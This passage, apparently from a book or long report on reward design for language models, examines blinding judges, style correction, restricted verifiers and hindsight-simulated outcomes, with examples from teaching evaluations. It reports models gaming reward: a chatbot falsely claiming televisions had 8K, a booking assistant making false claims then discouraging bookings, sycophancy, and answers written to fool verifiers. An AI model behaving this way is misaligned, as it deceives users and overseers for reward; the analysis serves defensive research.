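*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment at a computer science conference. Reviewers who saw authors' names were significantly more likely to recommend papers by famous authors or from top institutions. But reviewers could bid for the papers they wanted, and those who saw names bid for different ones, so part of the difference may come from who reviewed which papers.

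Much of the institutional gap remained after Uchida's blinding. Blind reviewers still scored applicants from top institutions 0.54 points higher, presumably because of something in the submissions themselves. That could be better research or more polished writing, and hiding names doesn't show which.

### Why a screen is not enough for text

The main obstacle to using blinding with language models is that the misleading cues can be in the answers themselves. People who rate model answers usually don't know which model wrote them, so the step that helped the students in Uchida's study is already in place. The evaluators in Wen's study didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training, and they still accepted far more wrong answers from the trained model.

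Goldin and Rouse explain why a screen could work for musicians. Each candidate spent 5 to 10 minutes playing short excerpts that the orchestra had chosen, which left little room for a personal style. They contrast this with an academic paper, whose writing style, methods and citations can reveal its author. Search engines make the author easier to identify. *Emerging trends in peer review*, a survey of journals' practices, reports that the American Economic Association gave up double-blind review partly for that reason and partly because of its cost. A model's answer is like the paper in that its tone, length and layout come with its content, so a developer who wants to hide them has to alter the text that the judge reads.

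The amplification formula gives the expected benefit of hiding a cue. In the earlier invented example, raters' 55% preference for a cue raised its share of answers from 20% to 65% at $\beta = 10$. If that cue is a confident tone and the judge can't detect it at all, confident and plain answers of equal quality get the same reward, so training leaves the share at the base policy's 20%. If a quarter of the reward gap remains, the share rises to 29%.

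### Rewriting answers before judging them

The most direct counterpart to the screen is a second language model that rewrites every answer in the same plain style and to a similar length. The judge compares the rewritten versions, and the policy receives the resulting reward for its original answer, which is the version users see.

A rewriting model could plausibly hide misleading cues from the judge, since Bharadwaj's matched pairs depended on such models adding and removing single cues. Rewriting might also help with AI judges that favour their own phrasing, because they would see the rewriter's phrasing instead. Making tangled programs more readable might also have exposed the mistakes that Wen's evaluators missed, although Wen's team did not try this.

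The rewriter can undermine training by improving the answer. A capable model that tidies a tangled program may also fix a bug, and one that shortens a rambling explanation may drop a contradiction that would have warned the rater. The policy is then rewarded for the rewriter's changes and learns that it can leave such faults in. Telling the rewriter to preserve the facts does not guarantee that it will. Ibrahim's team gave GPT-4o that instruction, and the models trained on its rewrites still became less accurate, though perhaps for other reasons.

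Some misleading cues also survive a faithful rewrite. A rewriter that keeps every claim will keep the invented statistics about open-access publishing, because they are claims. Rewriting works for cues in tone and layout, but someone has to check for fabricated evidence.

Rewriting each answer takes one more model call, or about a million calls for a training run like Mahmoud's in medicine. That may be practical with a small model, but a small model is more likely to garble a technical answer.

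### Correcting for style after the vote

Chatbot Arena's style control leaves the answers alone and corrects the statistics instead. The site ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. Style control adds terms for differences in length and formatting:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)$$

Here $P$ is the chance that model A's answer beats model B's, $\theta$ is a model's strength, $s$ measures a style feature such as length, and $\gamma$ is the weight that voters seem to give it. The fit estimates $\theta$ and $\gamma$ together. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, a difference of 0.41 in log odds, but its answers are one unit longer and $\gamma$ is 0.3. That leaves a difference in strength of 0.11, so A's expected win rate against B would be about 53% if their answers were equally long.

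This needs no new votes and no rewriting. Its weakness is the estimate of $\gamma$, which comes from votes on ordinary answers, where style and content vary together. Bharadwaj's figures for jargon show how wrong such an estimate can be. Annotators' recorded choices correspond to a weight of about +0.18 for jargon, while people's choices between answers that differed only in jargon correspond to −1.33. A correction based on the first number would penalize expert answers for jargon, which people already dislike, and so remove points that their expertise had earned.

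A mistake of this kind misplaces a few models in a ranking, but in a reward it changes what the policy learns. Subtracting $\gamma s$ from the reward penalizes style, like the agreement penalty discussed earlier, and the results with length are not encouraging. Wang's length penalty made judges like the trained model less, and in the work on overoptimization in methods without a reward model, correcting for length did not stop quality from declining.

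### Hiding the user's opinion

A judge who doesn't know what the user believes can't reward an answer for agreeing with it. The developer therefore removes the opinion from the judge's copy of the prompt. If the user writes "I think modern art is lazy compared with classical technique, don't you?", the policy answers that prompt, but the judge sees a question about how the two compare.

Whether misleading cues can be hidden depends on who the judge is. Users who click a thumbs-up button and Chatbot Arena's voters already know their own opinions, so the method can't help with their feedback, including the feedback that OpenAI blamed for flattery in GPT-4o. Developers can hide cues from hired raters who judge strangers' prompts, but in Bharadwaj's test such raters showed no overall preference for agreement, so they have little bias to remove. The method could help with AI judges, which see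 only what the developer sends them and clearly favoured the sycophantic version in the same test.

Even then, the answer can reveal the user's opinion to the judge, for example by opening with "You're right that modern art takes less skill." The developer has to remove such phrases too, which brings back the risks of rewriting.

The judge also needs to see some of the user's opinions. If a user asks how much of a herbal remedy to take and says they believe it can replace insulin, the best answer addresses that belief first. To a judge who never saw the belief, that part of the answer would seem irrelevant. Hosking's raters marked answers as factually wrong more often when the researchers paired them with the wrong prompt, so the judge might well mark the best answer down. Removing an opinion is safer when the correct answer doesn't depend on it, as with a quiz question.

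### Limiting what a verifier sees

The three methods so far hide features of the answer or the question. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, hide part of the evidence instead. They train a model to answer questions about pictures, charts and documents, and check each answer against a rubric.

For a photograph of a clock, a criterion might require the answer to give the time as 3:40. A language model extracts the time stated in the answer, and a simple program compares it with 3:40. The model sees neither the photograph nor the correct time. If it saw them, it might report 3:40 for an answer that discussed several possible times without settling on one. Mahmoud's verifiers made a similar error when they gave credit for things the answers hadn't stated. For criteria that no program can check, a language model judges the answer using a written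 reference answer, also without seeing the photograph.

Yu and colleagues tested the verifier on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 with deliberately introduced defects, 250 of each of four kinds. The last three columns give the rate of false credit for three of those kinds.

| What the verifier could see | Accuracy on ordinary answers | No final answer given | Wrong but plausible | Written to trick the verifier |
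|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what it needs | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| The picture as well | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| The correct values as well | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |

Restricting the verifier hardly changed its accuracy on ordinary answers, so a developer who tested it only on those would see no reason for the restrictions. They helped mainly on answers that never reached a conclusion and on answers written to trick the verifier. Some differences are based on few answers, and even the restricted verifier gave false credit to 18% of the answers written to trick it.

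The audit measures the verifier's mistakes on prepared answers, not what a policy would learn from those mistakes. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, policies trained with the whole method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than policies rewarded only for a correct final answer. But the method also changed how the reward combined the criteria, so the gain can't be credited to hiding the cues.

Restricting what a verifier sees takes few resources and often shortens its prompts, but it can easily go wrong. In Wen's reading experiment, the reward model never saw the passage, and the policy learned to argue persuasively for guesses. Yu's verifier doesn't see the picture, but the comparison program or the written reference still supplies the correct value. A developer can safely withhold evidence from one part of the judge only if another part still uses it to check the answer.

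### When style is part of the quality

Tidying an explanation before the judge reads it hides more useful information than a blind audition does, because clarity is part of what makes an explanation good, while a violinist's appearance doesn't affect the sound. If the judge always reads a tidied version, the policy gets no reward for writing clearly, and training may let its prose get worse as long as the rewriter can still follow it.

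The same problem arises with kindness. In the *RLHF Book*'s example of a user panicking about a presentation, rewriting the blunt reply and the warm one in a common style would make them nearly identical, and the judge would have to rate them equal. Developers now use preference data mainly to train for such differences, so hiding style everywhere would remove most of the reason for collecting it.

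A developer can have one judge read the rewritten version and decide whether the content is right, and another read the original and rate how well it serves the reader. The second score should count only if the first is good enough, since adding the scores would let charm make up for errors. Yu and colleagues use a rule of this kind within their rubrics, giving an answer zero reward if it fails any essential criterion or only half meets two of them, whatever it earns on the additional criteria. Asking one judge for both scores would probably not work, because the overall preferences of Feuer's AI judges were almost perfectly correlated with their scores for style.

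### When the policy moves to another cue

Suppose that raters prefer a confident tone 55% of the time and lists 53% of the time, that reward depends only on these two features, and that each feature appears independently in 20% of base answers. At $\beta = 10$, training raises the share of confident answers to 65% and the share with lists to 45%. If the developer hides the tone from raters and keeps $\beta$ the same, the share with lists still rises to 45%, so in the formula, hiding one cue doesn't push the policy towards another.

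In practice, developers often train until the policy has moved a certain distance from the base policy, or until the reward stops rising. In the example, training to the same distance with the tone hidden from the judge requires nearly twice the pressure, and the share of lists rises from 45% to 72% because all the change that had been split between two cues now goes into one.

A policy can also learn another way to give the same impression. Precise figures can make an answer sound confident, just as its tone can, and they remain after a rewriter neutralizes the tone. If raters have been relying on confidence instead of checking, they may then rely more on the figures, which would increase the reward advantage of invented statistics.

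The closest recorded case is Williams's booking environment, where filtering the training data stopped the policy's false booking claims but led it to talk users out of booking. The filter deleted examples rather than hiding a cue from the judge, but it also removed one way to earn reward. Counting only false booking claims would have made the filter look completely successful.

### Choosing a cue to hide and checking the result

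1. Measure the reward gap for each suspected cue with the paired-answer test. Hiding is worth the trouble only where the gap is clearly positive. If the reward model favours a cue that people don't, adding training pairs is a more direct repair.

2. Ask whether users would be worse off without the cue. If they would, as with clarity, let a second judge reward it separately.

3. Match the method to where the cue is. Rewriting suits tone and layout, while removing the opinion suits questions with one right answer. Withholding the correct value suits a verifier that only has to report what an answer says. For invented evidence, none of these will do, and the judge needs the source or the time to look it up.

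4. Check that the cue is really gone. Show someone 200 of the altered pairs and ask which answer originally had the cue. Pure guessing gives 50%, within about 7 points either way. Uchida gave her blind reviewers an optional question about who the authors were, and most of the guesses were wrong.

5. Check that the substance is still there, using pairs with one correct and one wrong answer. In the earlier invented example, a confident tone on the wrong answer cut the correct answer's wins from 80% to 65%. After hiding, the 65% should climb back towards 80%. If the 80% drops instead, the alteration is destroying content or repairing errors.

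6. Train two copies of the policy, one with the cue hidden and one without, and stop both at the same distance from the base policy. Compare them on quality, using a measure kept out of training, and on every other cue from step 1. Then read a sample of the highest-scoring answers from the copy trained with the cue hidden, because a new trick may not be on the list.

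## Waiting for outcomes before giving the reward

Rubrics and blinding change how an evaluator judges an answer, but the evaluator still judges it before anyone has used it. A shopper finds out whether a chatbot's advice was good when the television arrives, and a student finds out how well they were taught calculus when an engineering course requires it. Delaying the reward until then should reduce the advantage of a charming performance.

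A developer who waits for outcomes can either ask the evaluators for another opinion later or measure what happened without using their opinions. People often confuse these two methods. Researchers studying university teaching have tried both, with very different results.

### Asking the same students years later

Overall and Marsh (1980), in *Students' evaluations of instruction*, had the same students rate their courses at the end of the course and again several years later, at least a year after graduating. According to Marsh and Hocevar, the average ratings were nearly the same both times. A class's average at the end of the course had a correlation of 0.83 with its average years later.

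Marsh and Hocevar consider this an answer to the claim that students would rate their teachers differently once they had to use the material. It is, but it doesn't show that the ratings were accurate. The students may have judged well the first time, or nothing may have happened since to correct a wrong impression. A graduate who struggles with statistics at work took the course only once, so they can't tell whether another teacher would have prepared them better.

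A developer who asks users to rate a conversation again a month later should therefore expect roughly the same rating, unless the users have since learned something relevant to the answer.

### Measuring how students did in later courses

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, measured how teaching at the United States Air Force Academy affected students later. The registrar assigns students to class sections at random, so good students can't seek out good professors. All sections of a course share a syllabus and an exam. In introductory calculus, each professor marks the same exam question for every student, so a lenient professor can't raise only their own class's grades. Students with a poor calculus teacher must still take the later mathematics, science and engineering courses that build on calculus.

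The data covered 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. For each calculus professor, Carrell and West estimated the effect on students' grades in that course and in the later courses. On either measure, a professor one standard deviation better than average raised grades by about 5% of a standard deviation. But the professors who did well on one measure mostly did not do well on the other.

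| What is compared across calculus professors | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Student ratings and effect on calculus grades | 0.36 |
| Student ratings and effect on grades in later courses | −0.31 |
| Effect on calculus grades and effect on grades in later courses | −0.68 |

The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in student ratings and seventh in calculus grades.

These correlations rest on noisy estimates for individual professors. Carrell and West's model also estimates directly how the two effects on grades vary together, and that estimate implies a correlation of only about −0.15, which is not significantly different from zero. Higher ratings went with worse later grades on all six rating questions they report, but three of the results were only marginally significant. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered all subjects, they describe the ratings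 more mildly as "poor predictors" of later achievement. The ratings did not identify the professors who prepared students best, and they may have favoured the ones who prepared them worst.

*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2011) repeated the test at Bocconi University in Italy, which also assigned students to teachers at random. In later courses, students of the best teachers did better than students of the worst by about 43% of a standard deviation. Teachers who were more effective by this measure got lower ratings from students. Braga and colleagues explain this with a model in which students rate a course by how pleasant it was. In support, they report that the ratings also changed with the weather.

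Carrell and West can only speculate about why the calculus professors differed. Every professor had a copy of the exam in advance, and Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may have stuck closely to what it tested, while experienced ones taught more broadly. Students of associate and full professors got lower grades in calculus than students of lecturers, but higher grades later. Both differences were about 0.7 standard deviations of the professors' effects on grades.

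*Students' Evaluations of University Teaching* (Marsh, 1984) defends student ratings by arguing that effective teaching has no single criterion, so no single study can prove or refute their validity. The review found the ratings relatively valid against a variety of indicators, and the 0.36 correlation with calculus grades fits that finding. Grades in later courses don't capture everything a teacher gives students. But a university that wants its calculus course to prepare engineers has good reason to care about grades in later courses, and the ratings did not help predict them.

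### Rating the advice after seeing what it led to

A third option is to keep the evaluator and show them the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) train chatbots this way in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). A language model simulates the outcome, because letting real people suffer the consequences of bad advice would be costly and unethical. In their main example, a chatbot advises customers of an online shop.

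1. The chatbot gives advice. It can see the prices and features of three televisions, while the customer can't see the features and sometimes can't see the prices. The customer needs 8K resolution and asks which models have it.

2. The customer decides to buy one of the three or nothing.

3. A language model simulates the consequence, which here is whether the chosen television turns out to have 8K resolution.

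4. The customer rates the advice. Having dealt with the chatbots of two shops, the customer chooses the one that gave better service. These choices train the chatbot in the usual way, either through a reward model or directly.

Ordinary training on immediate feedback skips the third step. The chatbots were Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulated both the customers and the world, so no person took part in the training.

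Immediate ratings depend on how the customer expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot influences that expectation. In simplified form, the reward for an answer $y$ is

$$R_{\text{immediate}}(y) = \sum_o b_y(o)\,u(o)$$

where $u(o)$ is the value of outcome $o$ to the customer and $b_y(o)$ is how likely the customer thinks it is after reading the answer. The chatbot can raise this reward by exaggerating. With hindsight, the reward becomes

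$$R_{\text{hindsight}}(y) = \sum_o q_d(o)\,u(o)$$

where $d$ is the customer's decision and $q_d(o)$ is the simulator's probability of each outcome after that decision. The answer now affects the reward only through what the customer decides to do. In practice the evaluator also reads the conversation, so a pleasant tone may still earn something.

To check whether customers were really better off, Liang and colleagues defined a utility that they did not use in training:

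$$U = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the customer buys a product that fails the requirement} \\ 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{if the customer buys a suitable product} \end{cases}$$

A customer who pays $500 for a suitable television when a $400 one would have been enough gets a utility of 400/500, or 0.8. If five customers do this, two buy nothing, and three buy an unsuitable television, the average utility of all ten is (4 + 0 − 3)/10, or 0.1.

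The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter chatbot. Satisfaction is the customer's rating, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimization | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
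| Direct preference optimization | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, since only those purchases have a negative score. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility both rose, though satisfaction ended well below the near-perfect level reached with immediate feedback. In one case, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did. In similar experiments with restaurant recommendations and course advice, satisfaction also rose and utility fell under immediate feedback.

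### Tests with real people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online, half to use a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half to use one trained with hindsight. Each participant had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, once before learning whether the product met the requirement and once after. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

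| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally. A developer who ended a user trial there would have seen no reason to prefer either, and OpenAI had relied on users' first impressions when it released the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. The first ratings of the chatbot trained with hindsight were higher when the purchase was better, but those of the other chatbot had no significant relationship with how the purchase turned out, presumably because training on such ratings had taught it to get high ratings whether or not the purchase was good.

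The typical participant finished in about five minutes, so the second rating fell because of what people had learned, not because time had passed. Overall and Marsh's students had years to reconsider, but nobody showed them how another teacher's students had done. Later ratings are more accurate because raters have information about the outcome, so a developer who can supply that information at once does not need to wait.

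The purchases were imaginary, so participants lost no money when a product disappointed them. The only requirement was a single feature that the product either had or lacked, which made disappointment unusually easy to recognise.

The training also had some effect outside the shop. The original 8-billion-parameter model's question-answering accuracy was 0.41 on a benchmark of factual errors. Accuracy was 0.38 after training in the shop on immediate feedback and 0.52 after training there with hindsight.

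### Whether an inaccurate simulator is harmless

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight simulation works even if the simulator is inaccurate. Its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the customer's expectations.

That is right about deception, but a policy can also exploit a simulator's errors without deceiving anyone. If the simulator misjudges decision $d$ by an amount $\varepsilon_d$, the reward gap between advice that leads to decision 1 and advice that leads to decision 2 is

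$$(U_1 - U_2) + (\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2)$$

An error that applies equally to both decisions cancels, while an error that flatters one of them remains, and training amplifies it.

Suppose, in an invented example, that refurbished laptops are 0.1 worse for customers than new ones, but the simulator rates them 0.3 too high because its data contain too many enthusiastic reviews. It then scores them 0.2 above new ones. If the base policy recommends refurbished laptops 20% of the time, training at $\beta = 10$ raises that share to 65%, whereas training with an accurate simulator would lower it to 8%. The chatbot can steer customers to the worse laptops in this way even if it describes every laptop honestly.

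The paper's theorem doesn't cover this problem. It limits the error from stopping the simulation after $N$ steps to at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight that each step has relative to the one before, and $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest rewards possible at any step. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and rewards range over 1 point, the limit is about 1.1 points after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. A longer simulation thus makes the evaluator's judgment nearly as good as if they had seen everything that followed, provided that each simulated step is accurate.

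An experiment with a weaker simulator is somewhat reassuring. When the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's own model replaced the large one as the simulator in reinforcement learning, utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far above the −0.71 under immediate feedback. But in this shop the simulator only has to predict whether a product has a listed feature, which a small model can often get right. Advising someone on whether to leave a job for a start-up would require predicting years of events that no product list contains. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple simulator query may not be enough for complex situations that unfold in stages.

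The simulated customers also need to behave like real ones. In a separate check on ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each, the large model preferred the same shop as the majority every time, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%, and all ten scenarios involved the same kind of shop.

### Outcomes the customer never sees

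A customer who buys one dishwasher doesn't learn about the others. Liang and colleagues report a failure involving a customer who wanted adjustable racks at the lowest price. Option A had them for $950 and option B for $770, while the listing for option C, at $584, did not mention them. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that A and C both had adjustable racks, and the customer bought C. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that A was the only suitable option, so the customer bought it without learning that B also had adjustable racks and was $180 cheaper.

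That purchase has a utility of 770/950, or 0.81. A customer who learns only that the racks adjust will be satisfied, so their feedback won't train the chatbot to mention B next time. Evaluators who see every product's details would notice the omission. Liang and colleagues also tested feedback with this information, which they call oracle hindsight, but real customers rarely have it.

Evaluators learn even less about outcomes when nothing is bought. In the study with real people, participants who did not buy learned nothing further before their second rating, so that rating would not correct a chatbot that wrongly told a customer no product was suitable. Williams's booking assistant exploited a similar gap in feedback when it talked users out of booking. To close this gap, a developer could occasionally show evaluators the best option the customer passed up, which is possible in a simulation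 or wherever a full list of options exists.

### Conversations that users may come to regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings by real users in conversations where following the AI could do harm. The researchers, from Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for conversations with Claude that had "disempowerment potential", meaning they could lead users to believe false things or to hand over moral judgments or decisions that depend on their own values. Severe cases of any kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations, but they were more common when users discussed relationships and other personal matters.

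They sampled more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. The pattern held across subjects, so it wasn't only because people rate personal conversations more kindly.

In conversations with signs that the harm had already happened, ratings differed by type of harm. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average, while users who had acted against their own values, or accepted a moral judgment that wasn't really theirs, gave far fewer. In a group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached to partners, relatives or people they were dating, and often regretted it at once. One user explained, "it wasn't me". In another group of about 50, users came to believe in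 conspiracies, such as coordinated surveillance. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of these beliefs, and most went on believing.

A delayed rating would have corrected the reward for the drafted messages but not for the conspiracies. Someone who confronts a neighbour over an imaginary plot and gets an angry reply may well take the anger as proof of the plot. If asked again a year later, that user would give another thumbs-up, much as Overall and Marsh's students gave the same ratings years later. To correct the reward in such cases, a developer would need a measurement that doesn't depend on the user's beliefs.

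The low ratings for regretted actions partly result from the method, which often identified those conversations by users' expressions of regret. Users also choose which conversations to rate, and each rating covers the whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. The study does establish that users often approve of such conversations when they rate them, and training on thumbs-up data would use that approval as its signal.

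Sharma and colleagues also tested an Anthropic reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 invented prompts chosen because they tended to draw out disempowering replies, the model sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

### Answers that can be checked at once

Developers can reward outcomes without waiting or asking anyone mainly in mathematics and programming. An automatic check there takes seconds, concerns only that answer, and reveals nothing about a user's life. Wen's models improved when they were rewarded for true correctness instead of a stand-in for approval.

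Passing a test is still only an early outcome. A program that passes every test today may be too tangled to change next year, and a student given a correct solution to one calculus problem may be unable to solve the next. Carrell and West found this difference between the calculus exam and the courses after it. The table lists what a developer could measure for different requests.

| Request | Measurable outcome | When it is known | What the measure misses |
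|---|---|---|---|
| Solve an equation | Match with the known solution | At once | Whether the user understood the method |
| Write a program | Tests passed | Within seconds or minutes | Untested faults, and how hard the code is to change |
| Recommend a product | Whether the buyer keeps it | Within weeks | A better product the buyer never heard of |
| Teach calculus | Marks in the next course | After months | What other teachers and the student's own effort contributed |
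| Advise on ending a relationship | None that everyone would accept | Never | Almost everything that matters |

For requests like the last one, people disagree about what a good outcome would be, and nobody can observe how the other choice would have gone. Parts of the answer can still be checked. If the user asks about moving out of a home they lease with their partner, a lawyer can check whether the answer describes the notice period correctly.

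### Delay, attribution and privacy

Wang's policies trained for 600 steps, so a developer who waited out a 30-day return period at each step would need 49 years to train them. A more practical method is to collect real outcomes in large batches and train a reward model to predict them. The policy would then be training on predictions again and could exploit their errors, so the developer would have to collect new outcomes from the updated policy periodically. In the simulations of repeated feedback and training discussed earlier, improvement levelled off after three rounds. If that holds here, a few batches, each taking a month, might be enough.

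The next difficulty is working out how much of an outcome the answer caused. Differences between calculus professors accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in students' grades, even though the professors had a whole course to affect them. One chatbot answer probably has less effect on a person's life than that. With so much unrelated variation, a single outcome is almost useless as a reward for a single answer.

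Random assignment solved this problem at the Air Force Academy, and a developer can do the same by giving two versions of a model to randomly chosen groups of users. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5% of a standard deviation in a later outcome, each group needs about 6,300 people, and detecting half that difference takes four times as many. The comparison shows which version led to better outcomes, but not which of its answers were responsible.

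Tracking outcomes also requires developers to know what people do after the conversation ends. Sharma and colleagues used software that summarised groups of conversations so that researchers would not read private ones. The software could examine only one conversation at a time, so if a user came back the next day and described in a new conversation how badly the advice had turned out, the study could not connect the two. Ordinary conversations are also deleted after a limited time, so the researchers used rated ones to study trends.

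Linking each user's conversations over months would make the outcomes more informative, but the most useful records would concern health, money and relationships, which users have most reason to keep private. Simulating outcomes and asking volunteers to report back both avoid this privacy problem, but volunteers may differ from other users in ways that affect the results.

### Outcomes that can be gamed

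An outcome is harder to fake than a good impression, but the people being evaluated can still game its measurement. The calculus professors knew the exam questions in advance, and Chicago teachers altered pupils' answer sheets. Performance in a later course is harder to manipulate because other professors teach it and the students sit a different exam. A developer can likewise hide a program's tests from the policy so that it can't write code that works only on those tests.

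The choice of outcome matters even more when the policy can influence the user. If a company rewards its assistant when people keep what they bought, the assistant can learn to recommend better products, or to persuade unhappy buyers that returning a product is too much trouble. Rewarding an assistant when people come back to it would be worse, because compulsive users would earn it some of the highest rewards. Sharma and colleagues describe users who consulted Claude compulsively, in conversations of 40 to more than 300 exchanges, sometimes about whether to shower or eat first.

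A developer can reduce the risk by using a delayed outcome only to choose between finished versions of a model, never as a reward during training. Choosing the better of two versions is best-of-N selection with $N = 2$, which can at most double the chance of releasing one that games the measure. Training on the measure could make gaming it the model's usual behavior, just as training made harmful replies to gameable users the norm in the earlier invented example.
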